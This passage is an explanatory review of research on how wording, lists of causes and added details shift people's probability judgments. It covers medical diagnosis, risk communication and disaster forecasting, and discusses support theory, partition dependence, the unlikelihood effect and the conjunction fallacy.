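Physicians routinely weigh one diagnosis against others. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 house officers (junior hospital doctors) at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old actress who had felt pain in her lower right abdomen for 12 hours and whose last period had been four weeks earlier.

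Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should therefore add up to 100%.

Doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list. On the long list, they gave the three new diagnoses and what remained of "none of the above" a total of 69%. The extra 19 points came from the two diagnoses that appeared on both lists, mostly from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. With the same information about the patient, a doctor working from the short list would have thought gastroenteritis about twice as likely as one working from the long list.

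Redelmeier and colleagues call this unpacking, but in the stricter use of the term it is splitting, because the doctors rated each new diagnosis separately. The long list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had overlooked, but appendicitis is such a common cause of pain in that part of the abdomen that few can have forgotten it.

### Four futures for one patient

Forgetting was even less likely in the second study. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer who had come to hospital with a heart attack but had no complications to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician rated how likely just one of four possible outcomes was.

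| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within one year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The man can have only one of these outcomes, so the total should be 100%, but the last two alone come to 124%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 134% to 194%. The physicians are also unlikely to have forgotten the other outcomes, which are all periods on a single timeline. Any physician knows that a patient who does not live ten years may live five. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that the question drew attention to one period and away from the rest.

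The third study tested whether people overrate any outcome they are asked about, using a question with only two possible outcomes. Among 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto, half judged the probability that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, so asking about an outcome is not enough to inflate its judged probability.

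Both results fit the general pattern of the misreading formula of Costello and Watts, but the numbers cause trouble. With four outcomes and a misreading rate of d, the total should be 1 + 2d. Applied to the physicians' averages, a calculation that Redelmeier and colleagues did not make, this gives:

1 + 2d = 1.64, so d = 0.32

With d at 32%, no average should fall below 32% or rise above 68%. Yet the physicians gave 14% to death during the admission and 26% to death within the year. Using the bottom of the confidence interval, 134%, lowers d to 17%, which is still more than 14%. Only about 13 physicians rated each outcome, however, so the 14% is imprecise. The account fits the four averages poorly if it uses one error rate for every outcome, though a version with a different rate for each could fit them all.

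Support theory sets no minimum on the probability people give an outcome. If the four outcomes have supports of about 6, 13, 33 and 48, and people count only 41% of the support for the outcomes the question doesn't name, the formula gives 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. These figures fit the four averages closely, but the formula needs four adjustable numbers to match them, so the fit is not a successful prediction. It does show that neglecting the alternatives can produce both a large excess and a low figure for one outcome, which the simple misreading formula does not allow.

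### From probabilities to a brain scan

In the fourth study, Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient to 148 fourth-year medical students and asked them for a decision. The patient was a 43-year-old journalist with two days of fever and headache. She had lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, and took steroids for it. She did not look sick, and the area over her frontal sinuses was tender.

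Half the students then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The others read a sentence that also named four more serious possibilities, among them bleeding around the brain and an infection inside the skull. Twenty percent of those who read the short sentence recommended a CAT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. With about 74 students in each group, the difference was roughly nine students.

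None of these students rated any diagnosis, so splitting cannot explain the result. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to testing unpacking in the strict sense, although it measured recommendations, so we can only infer what happened to the students' probability judgments. The choice of diagnoses in the longer sentence also matters. If it had listed four harmless causes of headache, it might not have raised the number of scans recommended.

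### Does the question contain a hint?

The doctors might have taken the mention of ectopic pregnancy as a hint about the patient, in which case changing their answers would be reasonable. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such hints may contribute to the effect but give three reasons for thinking they cannot explain all of it. First, a hint should raise the probability of whichever outcome the question names, so the answers for surviving and dying should have summed to more than 100%, but they summed to 99%. Second, the physicians who judged the farmer's future knew that colleagues were rating other outcomes, so they had little reason to read anything into the one they were given. Third, the effect appeared in non-medical experiments even when participants knew that the researchers had picked the possibility at random.

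These replies are convincing for the heart attack study. They are weaker for the other two, where the hint would come from the list as a whole. A doctor who sees a short list without appendicitis may assume someone has already ruled it out, and a student who reads a teacher's list of dangerous diagnoses may take it as advice to check for them. The three replies don't exclude either possibility. A better test would tell the doctors that a computer picked the named diagnoses at random from a medical textbook. If the list still changed their answers, they could not be responding to a hint.

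### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people dividing 100% among several options start with equal shares, then adjust them too little for what they know. This explanation does not depend on what people forget or neglect. It implies that the answers depend on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They argue that earlier explanations of the pruned-tree results, such as the idea that named causes come to mind more easily, cannot fully account for partition dependence.

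A simple way to write the idea is

answer = λ/K + (1 − λ)b

where K is the number of options, b is the share the person would give on their knowledge alone, and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 to 1. An option that gets 10% on knowledge alone would get 18% on a list of three with λ at one third, but only 12% on a list of six.

The figures for gastroenteritis closely match this explanation. Equal shares would be 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one, and the doctors gave 31% and 16%. Ectopic pregnancy fits less well. Because the answers had to total 100%, the doctors must have given it about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one. Under the formula, both diagnoses should fall by the same number of points when the list grows, but gastroenteritis fell by 15 and ectopic pregnancy by about 4. With some 30 doctors in each group, the difference could be due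 to chance.

The pruned trees are a clearer problem for the equal-shares explanation. With four options, equal shares are 25% each. If the students' knowledge alone would have led them to give the leftover category about 47%, as the full tree suggests, a pull towards 25% could have lowered their answer to 40% or 30%, but never below 25%. The students gave 14% and the mechanics 21.5%. People must therefore have undervalued the missing branches, whether or not they were also pulled towards equal shares.

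The equal shares are less obvious when a question names only one possibility. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of work by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Depending on the wording, people may think of two possibilities, hotter or not, and start from 1/2, or they may compare Sunday with each of the other six days and start from 1/7. The physicians with one outcome to rate may also have started from 1/2. If so, the formula is the same as the misreading formula with λ/2 in place of d, and it has the same floor of 32%.

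*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that when people give a range instead of a single probability, the lower and upper ends of the range also depend on how many options they see.

### Which figures are nearer the truth

With causes of death, the separate ratings came closer to the mortality statistics than the packed answer did, because people badly underrated disease either way. In the heart attack study, however, Redelmeier and colleagues write that all four groups of physicians overestimated the frequencies in the medical literature. They do not print those frequencies, but if the four outcomes' true frequencies total 100%, the physicians' estimates were too high by an average of 16 points.

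If the physicians' answers would sum to 100%, as the students' did, a physician who gives 69% to survival beyond ten years leaves 31% for the packed alternative, death within ten years. The other three groups each rated one component of that alternative, and their averages totaled 95%. Since all four averages were too high, the man's real chance of dying within ten years must lie between 31% and 95%. Physicians therefore judged it too low when it was packed into one category and too high when they rated its components separately.

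The published frequencies are an imperfect standard for this patient. Redelmeier and colleagues cite a community-wide study, covering 1975 to 1988, that was mainly about cardiogenic shock, a failure of the heart to pump enough blood. The farmer had normal blood pressure and no complications, so his prospects may have been better than average. If so, the physicians' 69% for long survival was too high by less than it appears, and their 14% for an early death was too high by more.

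For cars, the closest thing to a record of real breakdowns is the opinion of the mechanics who saw the full tree. They attributed 44% of failures to the starting system, ignition, mischief and other problems combined. The students estimated 47% with the full tree and 14% with the pruned one, so the full tree brought them much closer to the mechanics on the leftover category. For the battery, which the mechanics blamed for 41% of failures, the students were closer with the pruned tree (43%) than with the full one (26%). This was only because removing branches happened to raise their estimate for a cause they had underrated.

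Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. This is sensible when a doctor would otherwise weigh one diagnosis against a vague "something else". But the advice doesn't specify how finely to divide the categories, and if Fox and Clemen are right, the choice of list affects the answer even when the list is complete. One precaution is to have different people work from different lists of the same possibilities. If "abdominal infection" gets 30% as a single item and a total of 50% when split into three, the gap gives some idea of how much the answer depends on the list.

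The pull towards equal shares matters most for rare causes. If one of a fault tree's seven branches accounts for one failure in a thousand, an otherwise well-informed person with a λ of just 0.1 would give that branch 0.1/7 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 1.5%, which is 15 times too high. An analyst who asks about a long list of unlikely accidents may therefore overestimate the probability of many of them and still miss the one that happens, as when a fire reached the cables at Browns Ferry.

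## Disease risk when more detail lowers the figure

More detail does not always make a disease seem more probable. Listing examples left the judged probability unchanged in some experiments and lowered it in others. This matters because doctors and health agencies often explain a risk by listing its causes.

### Untypical diseases

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared packed descriptions, which named only a category, with unpacked ones, which named a few examples and added a catch-all for the rest. People judged the two descriptions about equally probable when the examples were typical of the category, but judged the unpacked one less probable when the examples were atypical. For instance, they judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from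 "a disease".

Under support theory, that should not happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that people give "a disease" 60% and the list 50%. The alternative, death from something other than disease, is the same in both questions, so we can set its support at 40 in both. The support for the packed description is then 60, because 60/(60 + 40) is 60%, and the support for the list is 40, because 40/(40 + 40) is 50%. But the list covers all the same diseases, and in the 1997 version of the theory, naming the parts of an event cannot lower its support. Sloman and colleagues, including Rottenstreich, who had written the 1997 revision with Tversky, concluded that support theory could not explain their findings as it stood.

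The result for typical examples fits the 1997 inequality, which allows the two supports to be equal. But it casts doubt on one of the theory's two reasons for expecting a rise. If people gave a possibility more weight just because they saw it written down, naming cancer would make death from disease seem more likely, even to someone who had already thought of cancer.

Sloman and colleagues proposed that people interpret categories narrowly. As Hadjichristidis and colleagues explain the idea, someone who reads "a disease" thinks of a few typical diseases and judges those, while someone who reads a list thinks mainly of the diseases on it. In support theory, the named examples join whatever already came to mind. In this account, they can take its place. Pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis may crowd out cancer and heart disease, which then count only as part of "any other disease", and people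 tend to undervalue leftover categories, as they did with the pruned fault trees. (The sampling account of Dasgupta and colleagues gives a similar reason, since people start their search from the examples in the question.)

An atypical example can raise or lower the judged probability, depending on whether it has more or less support than the examples it displaces. Tooth decay is not a typical disease, but it is very common, so mentioning it could well raise the judged probability that a randomly chosen adult has a disease. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that Sloman and colleagues also found such rises.

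The same thing happens when people estimate how long a job will take. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, found that naming some of a task's components could lengthen the estimate, shorten it or leave it unchanged. The effect depended on how typical the components were and when they came in the task. Naming untypical components that took a long time lengthened the estimates.

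People might also misread the list as covering only diseases like those it names, as with the Eastern European cities. Sloman and colleagues guarded against this by stating the alternative in the question, but some people may still read the list too narrowly.

### Symptoms that are hard to picture

A disease can also seem more or less likely depending on how easily people can imagine having it. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues start from earlier findings that people who imagine an event come to think it more likely. In one study, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime later believed more strongly that it could happen to them. The usual explanation was availability, because imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind. If that is right, people who struggle to picture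 an event should come to think it less likely.

Sherman and colleagues asked people about a disease whose symptoms were either easy to imagine, such as a headache, or hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. People who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than people who only read about them. Imagining the hard symptoms made people think they were less likely to catch it.

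Imagining symptoms differs from unpacking, because symptoms are not subcases of a disease. People also learned nothing new about their risk by imagining the symptoms, so the shifts in both directions were unjustified. A health campaign that asks people to picture a disease could therefore lower their estimates of their own risk if the disease causes damage they can't see.

Psychologists have found that when people recall many things they do that raise their risk of a disease, they may judge the risk to be lower than people who recall only a few. Recalling many is harder, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the risk is small. Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found a similar reversal when consumers imagined reasons why a product might fail. Imagining some reasons made failure seem more likely than imagining none, but as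 consumers imagined more, the judged probability rose and then fell.

In those studies, people had to come up with the causes themselves. When a question supplies the causes, people only have to read a longer description. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that the longer description can be enough to make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. For example, everyone knows that rolling an even number on a die means rolling a two, four or six, so listing the three numbers brings nothing new to mind and only makes the event sound more complicated. Redden and Frederick argue that people take this complexity as a sign that the event is unlikely.

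Their finding is hard to reconcile with the result for typical examples. People already have typical diseases in mind, so naming them should have lowered the judged probability, but Sloman and colleagues found no change. Perhaps the list made the diseases more noticeable but also made the question harder to read, and the two effects cancelled out. Or a few familiar names may not make a question much harder.

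Redden and Frederick's explanation also conflicts with Costello and Watts's revised misreading account, in which a harder description raises the judged probability of an unlikely event. If people instead take difficulty as a sign that an event is unlikely, a harder description should lower the judged probability even when it is already low. Most disasters have low probabilities, so a test with a rare disease and a long but familiar list of causes could help separate the two explanations.

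### Seven fleas and a 58% risk

In all these studies, people had to judge for themselves how likely the event was. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people the probability and found that extra detail could still change their answers.

The first experiment had 390 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone read that certain fleas lived in all parts of the world and answered a question to show they had understood. They then read that every person had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a newly discovered bacterial infection. The rest of the text differed between three groups. The first group read that 58% of people got the infection from one species of flea. The second read a list of seven species that could each cause it. The third read the same list with a percentage for each species, such as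 8%, which together added up to 58%.

Everyone then moved a slider between "Not likely at all" and "Extremely likely" to rate how likely people were to get the infection. The slider showed no numbers, but the software recorded its position from 0 to 100. Karmarkar and Kupor left out people who could not say afterwards which animal's bite caused the infection, and analysed the other 376.

| What people read, besides the 58% total | Mean slider position |
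|---|---|
| One species, responsible for the whole 58% | 56.24 |
| Seven species, without percentages | 61.07 |
| Seven species, each with its own percentage | 47.91 |

Listing the species raised the average by about 5 points, as support theory predicts. Adding the percentages to the same list lowered it by about 13 points, to 8 points below the average for a single species. People saw the infection's probability and gave one rating for the whole infection. This was not splitting, because nobody had to estimate the separate risks and Karmarkar and Kupor did not add up any answers.

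The narrow interpretation idea cannot explain the fall. Few people can have had a typical flea in mind, so the list had little to displace. The list was also complete, so it left no residual category for people to undervalue. These two features may also explain why the list without percentages raised the average, whereas listing typical diseases had made no difference. Hardly anyone would have thought of seven species of flea without help, so the list could add possibilities without displacing better ones.

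Karmarkar and Kupor propose that people combine small percentages in a way closer to averaging than adding. Seeing "8%" makes people think of reasons why the infection is unlikely, and several such thoughts lower their overall impression. This predicts that even one very small extra cause should lower the rating, although it slightly raises the true risk. They tested it with a medicine for constipation. One group read that the medicine gave 70% of people a headache through one protein. The other group read the same, and also that it gave another 0.001% a headache through a second protein, for a total of 70.001%. The second group rated a headache as less likely. The table shows this result with three others, all on a scale of 100.

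| Outcome and stated risk | One cause | Several causes with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Turmeric harms or boosts the immune system, 70% (six proteins) | 76.3 | 71.6 |
| Medicine causes a headache, 70% or 70.001% (two proteins) | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Pollen causes an allergic inflammation, 86% (two pollens) | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system, 96% (21 proteins) | 79.3 | 54.3 |

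The rating fell in both the harmful and the beneficial versions of the turmeric experiment, so people were not just using small numbers to reassure themselves. In another experiment, with 601 people and a 58% risk of headache, a list of nine proteins again raised the average, from 59.3 to 65.8, and the same list with percentages lowered it from 59.3 to 53.9.

The percentages also affected people's choices. Of those who read about a single protein, 50.5% asked to see where they could buy the best vitamin B12, compared with 43.5% of those who read about 21. In another experiment, people could order up to ten grams of a spice that protected them against an infection from fleas. They ordered about 7.6 grams when one species accounted for the whole 74% risk and about 6.9 grams when nine species shared it.

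A US National Institutes of Health factsheet about Alzheimer's disease provides a real counterpart to the invented fleas. In Medical Xpress's (2022) example, 25% of people have one copy of a gene linked to the disease and 2% have two. Karmarkar and Kupor found that people who read the two figures separately judged the total to be lower than did people who read only the combined figure of 27%.

### A few people with very low answers

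*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the data from these experiments and reported six new ones. It confirmed that the average falls, but found that much of the fall came from a small number of people. In the flea experiment, most people who saw the seven percentages still put the slider near 58. A minority put it far lower, and among people with higher ratings the difference between the groups disappeared.

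This pattern could arise if some people mistakenly averaged the seven percentages, which add up to 58 and have an average of about 8. If 17% of people answered 8 for this reason and everyone else answered like the group with one species, the overall average would fall from 56 to 48.

When Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants to explain their answers, they found some who had reasoned in this way. Some had worked out an average, and others had lost sight of the total. Of those who saw the separate percentages, 61% mentioned the 58% figure in their explanation, compared with 84% of those who read about one species. The people who mentioned it showed no unlikelihood effect. This is only a correlation, and some people may have made up a reason after giving a low answer, so the researchers also tried to prevent the mistakes.

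In a plain repeat of the flea experiment, the two groups differed by 0.70 standard deviations, a unit that allows for how much people's answers vary. With a pie chart of the seven risks, the difference fell to 0.23. In a third version, people first worked out how many residents of a town owned a car from the percentages who owned a Ford, a Honda and so on, and the difference was zero.

The effect was harder to remove with the two pollens, where the sums exercise reduced the difference from 0.85 to 0.37. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the flea experiments, because Ingendahl and colleagues randomly assigned people to do the exercise or not. The fall in the original pollen experiment had not come mainly from people with very low ratings either, so something else seems to lower the judged risk there. It could be the discouraging thoughts that Karmarkar and Kupor describe,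 but the evidence for them is weak. In the experiment where people wrote down their thoughts, 77% listed none about why a headache was unlikely, and the effect disappeared when Ingendahl and colleagues removed the roughly 5% who had listed only such thoughts.

With vitamin B12, a pie chart reduced the difference from 1.39 to 0.87. People who read about the 21 proteins never saw the total of 96%. When Ingendahl and colleagues later asked them for the sum, only eight gave the right number, so some of that large effect may come from the difficulty of adding 21 numbers while reading.

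Some people may also have thought the usual question was about catching the infection from a specific flea, in which case they were right to give a low figure. In a supplementary experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked separately how likely people were to catch it from a specific flea and from any type of flea. The percentages greatly lowered estimates for a specific flea but had no effect on estimates for any type.

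The slider is another reason for doubt, because many participants complained that they had aimed for 58 and missed because it had no markings. They were trying to reproduce a number, so their ratings are little evidence of how worried they felt. The decisions about vitamins and spices are better evidence that the percentages affected more than where people set the slider, although those effects were small.

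The advice for a health agency is much the same whichever explanation is right. If it wants people to know that a risk is 58%, it should state that total prominently, and if it also gives the separate percentages, it should show that they add up to 58%.

### Questions people know little about

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe a different kind of low figure, in which people's separate probabilities for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%. This is superadditivity, the opposite of what happened with causes of death. (Sloman and colleagues use the same word for the fall they found with untypical examples, although people there gave only one probability.)

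Judged probabilities can add up to less than 100% when people know little about the question. Suppose researchers ask one group how likely it is that the first of two obscure tropical diseases killed more people last year than the second, and ask another group how likely it is that the second killed more. A tie is practically impossible, so the two answers should add up to 100%. But if people in both groups can think of no reason to favour the disease in their question, they may each give it about 35%, for a total of 70%.

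The basic formula of support theory does not allow this, since it requires the two answers in a pair to add up to 100%. Macchi and colleagues suggest that people often judge how much evidence they have and turn that into a probability. Someone who looks mainly for evidence in favour of the named possibility will give a high figure when there is plenty and a low one when there is hardly any. This explanation fits well with the enhancement effect, in which the total also rose with the amount of evidence.

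A person who knows nothing about either disease might still say "fifty-fifty". If people in both groups did so, the two groups' answers would add up to 100%. The total falls below that only if people treat a lack of evidence for a disease as evidence against it. The effect of splitting is therefore hard to predict for unfamiliar hazards. If a doctor asks colleagues about many possible complications of a disease that none of them has treated, the separate ratings could add up to too much, as they did for the heart attack patient, or to too little.

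### Predicting a rise or a fall

Support theory's rule that naming an event's parts never lowers its judged probability is too simple. Predictions are better when they start from the kind of detail in the question.

| Detail | Likely effect on the judged probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | No change, or a fall if the list makes a familiar event harder to take in | Sloman and colleagues; Redden and Frederick |
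| Untypical examples with strong support | Rise | Sloman and colleagues |
| Untypical examples with weak support | Fall | Sloman and colleagues |
| A complete list of unfamiliar causes, without numbers | Rise | Karmarkar and Kupor |
| The same list with a small percentage for each cause | Fall on average, often because of a minority | Karmarkar and Kupor; Ingendahl and colleagues |
| Symptoms that people try to imagine | Rise if they are easy to picture, fall if they are hard | Sherman and colleagues |
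| Possibilities that people know little about and rate separately | Low ratings, which can total less than 100% | Macchi and colleagues |

A single message can combine details that have opposite effects. A warning about a rare disease with painful, familiar symptoms should lower the judged probability of disease in general because the example is untypical, but raise it because the disease is easy to imagine. The experiments give little indication of which effect would be stronger. Only the flea and headache studies combined two opposing kinds of detail, and in both, the percentages had more effect than the list.

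## A flood and an earthquake that causes one

In the disease experiments, people read more or fewer words about the same illness. Extra words can also narrow an event, which cannot make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule when forecasting disasters. In April 1982, the researchers asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. Half judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

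Hurricanes and burst dams could bring about the first event but not the second, so the second should have received the lower figure. (Strictly, the earthquake question did not say where the people would drown, but few students can have been thinking of a wave that reached Japan.)

Because the longer wording adds a detail instead of unpacking the flood, even equal estimates would have been a mistake. How much lower the estimate for the earthquake flood should have been depends on how many such floods have other causes. If Californian earthquakes caused a quarter of them, a 3.1% chance of the earthquake flood would imply a 12.4% chance of such a flood from any cause, more than five times the first group's estimate. The inconsistency may be much larger than the gap between 2.2% and 3.1%.

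### The scale and the averages

The students chose one of nine answers: less than 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, and 50% or more. Tversky and Kahneman averaged the answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. If one student answers 0.1% and another 10%, their geometric mean is 1%, the square root of 0.1 × 10. Their ordinary mean is 5.05%, almost the same as if the first student had answered zero. A geometric mean suits this scale because each step above 0.1% multiplies the figure by between 2 and 5.

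The geometric mean estimate for the flood caused by an earthquake was 1.4 times that for the flood alone. The step from 2% to 5% multiplies an estimate by 2.5, so the typical shift was less than half a step. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The geometric means depend on the number used for "less than 0.01%", but the significance test does not, because it uses only the order of the answers.

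### Professional forecasters

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One question was about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, and another was about a 30% drop in American oil consumption that year. As before, some people judged the outcome alone and others judged it together with a cause.

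| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Break in US–Soviet relations (forecasters) | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the oil effect was smaller than the diplomatic one because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of a rise in prices. An invasion of Poland is a less obvious cause of a diplomatic break. The flood question had the smallest ratio, but students answered it, so the ratio is hard to compare with the others.

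### Why a cause raises the figure

In the bank-teller problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most of them judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". The added detail fits Linda, but the flood question describes no person, so the earthquake must affect people's judgments differently. Tversky and Kahneman propose that when people think of a cause and its effect, they automatically form an impression of how strongly the cause would produce the effect, and that this impression influences how probable the two seem together.

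Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea with a question about a Mr. F., picked at random from a survey of men in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Another 90 students read a version that paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr. G. The heart attack and the age were each as likely as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the share of students making this error fell to 29%.

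This result counts against Costello and Watts's revised misreading account, in which people give an unlikely "and" event a higher estimate because it is harder to process. The version with two men is surely no easier to process than the version with one, yet it produced half as many errors.

A motive can have the same effect as a physical cause. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the finding also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction. In similar problems, adding a cause or motive tended to raise the judged probability if it explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely in itself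 and did not come to mind unprompted.

The explanation also involves anchoring. The probability of a cause and its effect together is

P(cause and effect) = P(cause) × P(effect, if the cause happens)

Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a probability of 0.2%, and a break in diplomatic relations a probability of 50% if the invasion happens. The probability of both should then be 0.1%. But Tversky and Kahneman argue that the 50% is more natural to think about. In their account, the forecaster starts from that figure and adjusts down too little, perhaps stopping at 0.5%.

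### Scenarios as forecasting tools

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is possible and help set limits on its probability. But they warn that relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading. An analyst can make a forecast more convincing by adding plausible causes and consequences, even though each addition can only make it less probable. A lawyer can make a case more convincing in the same way by guessing at a motive.

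They also warn that thinking in scenarios biases people towards outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, and away from outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a safety plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The plan works only if every step does, so its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A story in which the plan succeeds is plausible at every step. Failure is almost twice as probable, but it can start at any of the ten steps, each of which is unlikely to fail, so a story about one breakdown covers only a small part of the risk.

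### Misreading the question

The higher figures would not be errors if people had understood the question differently. For example, someone choosing between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. This misreading can't explain the forecasts, because the people who judged the flood or the diplomatic break alone never saw the longer version.

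The ambiguity of "and" is another possible explanation. "Bank tellers and feminists" can refer to everyone who belongs to either group, which would make it broader than "bank tellers" alone. Similarly, a forecaster could in principle have read the Polish question as asking for the chance of an invasion or a diplomatic break. The flood question avoids this problem because it uses "causing".

It is harder to rule out that some people answered a conditional question, such as how likely relations were to break if Russia invaded Poland. A small minority could account for the result. If 21% of the forecasters who read the scenario had answered 50% for this reason and the rest had answered 0.14%, the geometric mean would have been 0.47%. If the rest had given the scenario half the probability of a break for any reason, about 29% would have had to misread the question to produce the same mean. The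 significance test offers some protection because it uses only the order of the answers, not how extreme they are, but it does not exclude a misreading by this many people.

Tversky and Kahneman checked the conditional reading with another version of the heart-attack question. They asked students what percentage of the surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Students who gave a higher figure for the second group put it at 45% on average. Other students answered the conditional question, what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59%. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people don't simply substitute one question for the other. The averages show that not everyone did, but the 45% could also have come from a mixture of students who misread the question and students who didn't.

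A tennis question gives better evidence. In October 1980, 93 people ranked how likely various results were for Bjorn Borg if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set". Tversky and Kahneman then showed another 56 people sequences of won and lost sets and asked which sequences fitted each description. Almost all of them applied the longer description only when Borg lost the first set and won the match, and applied the shorter one whenever he lost the first set, whether or not he won the match. At least with this wording, people understood that "lose the first set" includes the cases where Borg goes on to win.

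Some critics reject the rule itself. *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (2014) argues that intelligent people fail to apply it in such problems because it often doesn't apply to real-world judgments. But Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule holds in several other systems for measuring belief, as well as in standard probability theory.

A better argument for the critics is that people were answering another question, such as which forecast is more useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is less likely to come true than one of 3% to 12%, but more informative. Tversky and Kahneman think this may contribute to the error but cannot explain why it appears in numerical estimates and bets.

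The evidence from bets is mixed. When 60 students were offered an imaginary $10 prize, 56% preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller, compared with the 85% who had called that description more probable. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites work by Charness and colleagues in which payment cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. But Sides, Osherson and colleagues found as many errors with bets as with probability judgments in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed bets that discouraged misreadings of both the single event and the combination, and still observed frequent errors. Money seems to help some people see how the two events are related, but misunderstanding of the word "probability" cannot explain all the errors.

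### The detail as a reminder

A forecaster who reads about an invasion of Poland may think of a cause of a diplomatic break that the other group overlooked. The two groups would then be judging from different knowledge, and the group that read about Poland might also have given a higher figure for a break of any kind. On this view, the forecasters who gave 0.14% made the mistake, because they didn't think of Poland.

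Tversky and Kahneman partly agree, since they describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen. But this explanation is less convincing for the professional forecasters. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so they would hardly have needed reminding that Soviet intervention was possible.

To separate reminding from the error, a researcher needs a wording that mentions the detail without requiring it. Tversky and Kahneman used one for Linda. On a scale from 1 to 9, different students gave an average of 3.3 to "bank teller", 3.9 to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" and 4.5 to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Merely mentioning feminism accounted for half of the rise, and making it part of the event accounted for the rest. (Some students may have taken "whether or not" as a hint that Linda had feminist leanings.)

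The equivalent for the forecasters would be "a suspension of relations, whether or not Russia invades Poland". If a third group judged this about 0.47% likely, being reminded of a possible invasion could explain the whole difference. If its answer fell between the other two groups' answers of 0.14% and 0.47%, as happened with Linda, part of the difference would still be an error.

### Counts and component questions

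Small changes to the heart-attack survey greatly reduced the errors. In one version, people estimated how many of 100 men were in each group instead of giving percentages. In another, they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, so they had an estimate of each component before judging the combination.

| Form of the question | Number of people | Gave the combination the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
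| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with the over-55s estimated first | 159 | 31% |
| Counts out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Counts out of 100, with the over-55s estimated first | 360 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think counts encourage people to picture individual men, which makes it easy to see that everyone in the combined group is also in the larger one. Training also helped. Among 62 advanced students who had taken a statistics course, only 28% made the error when the question used the original percentages.

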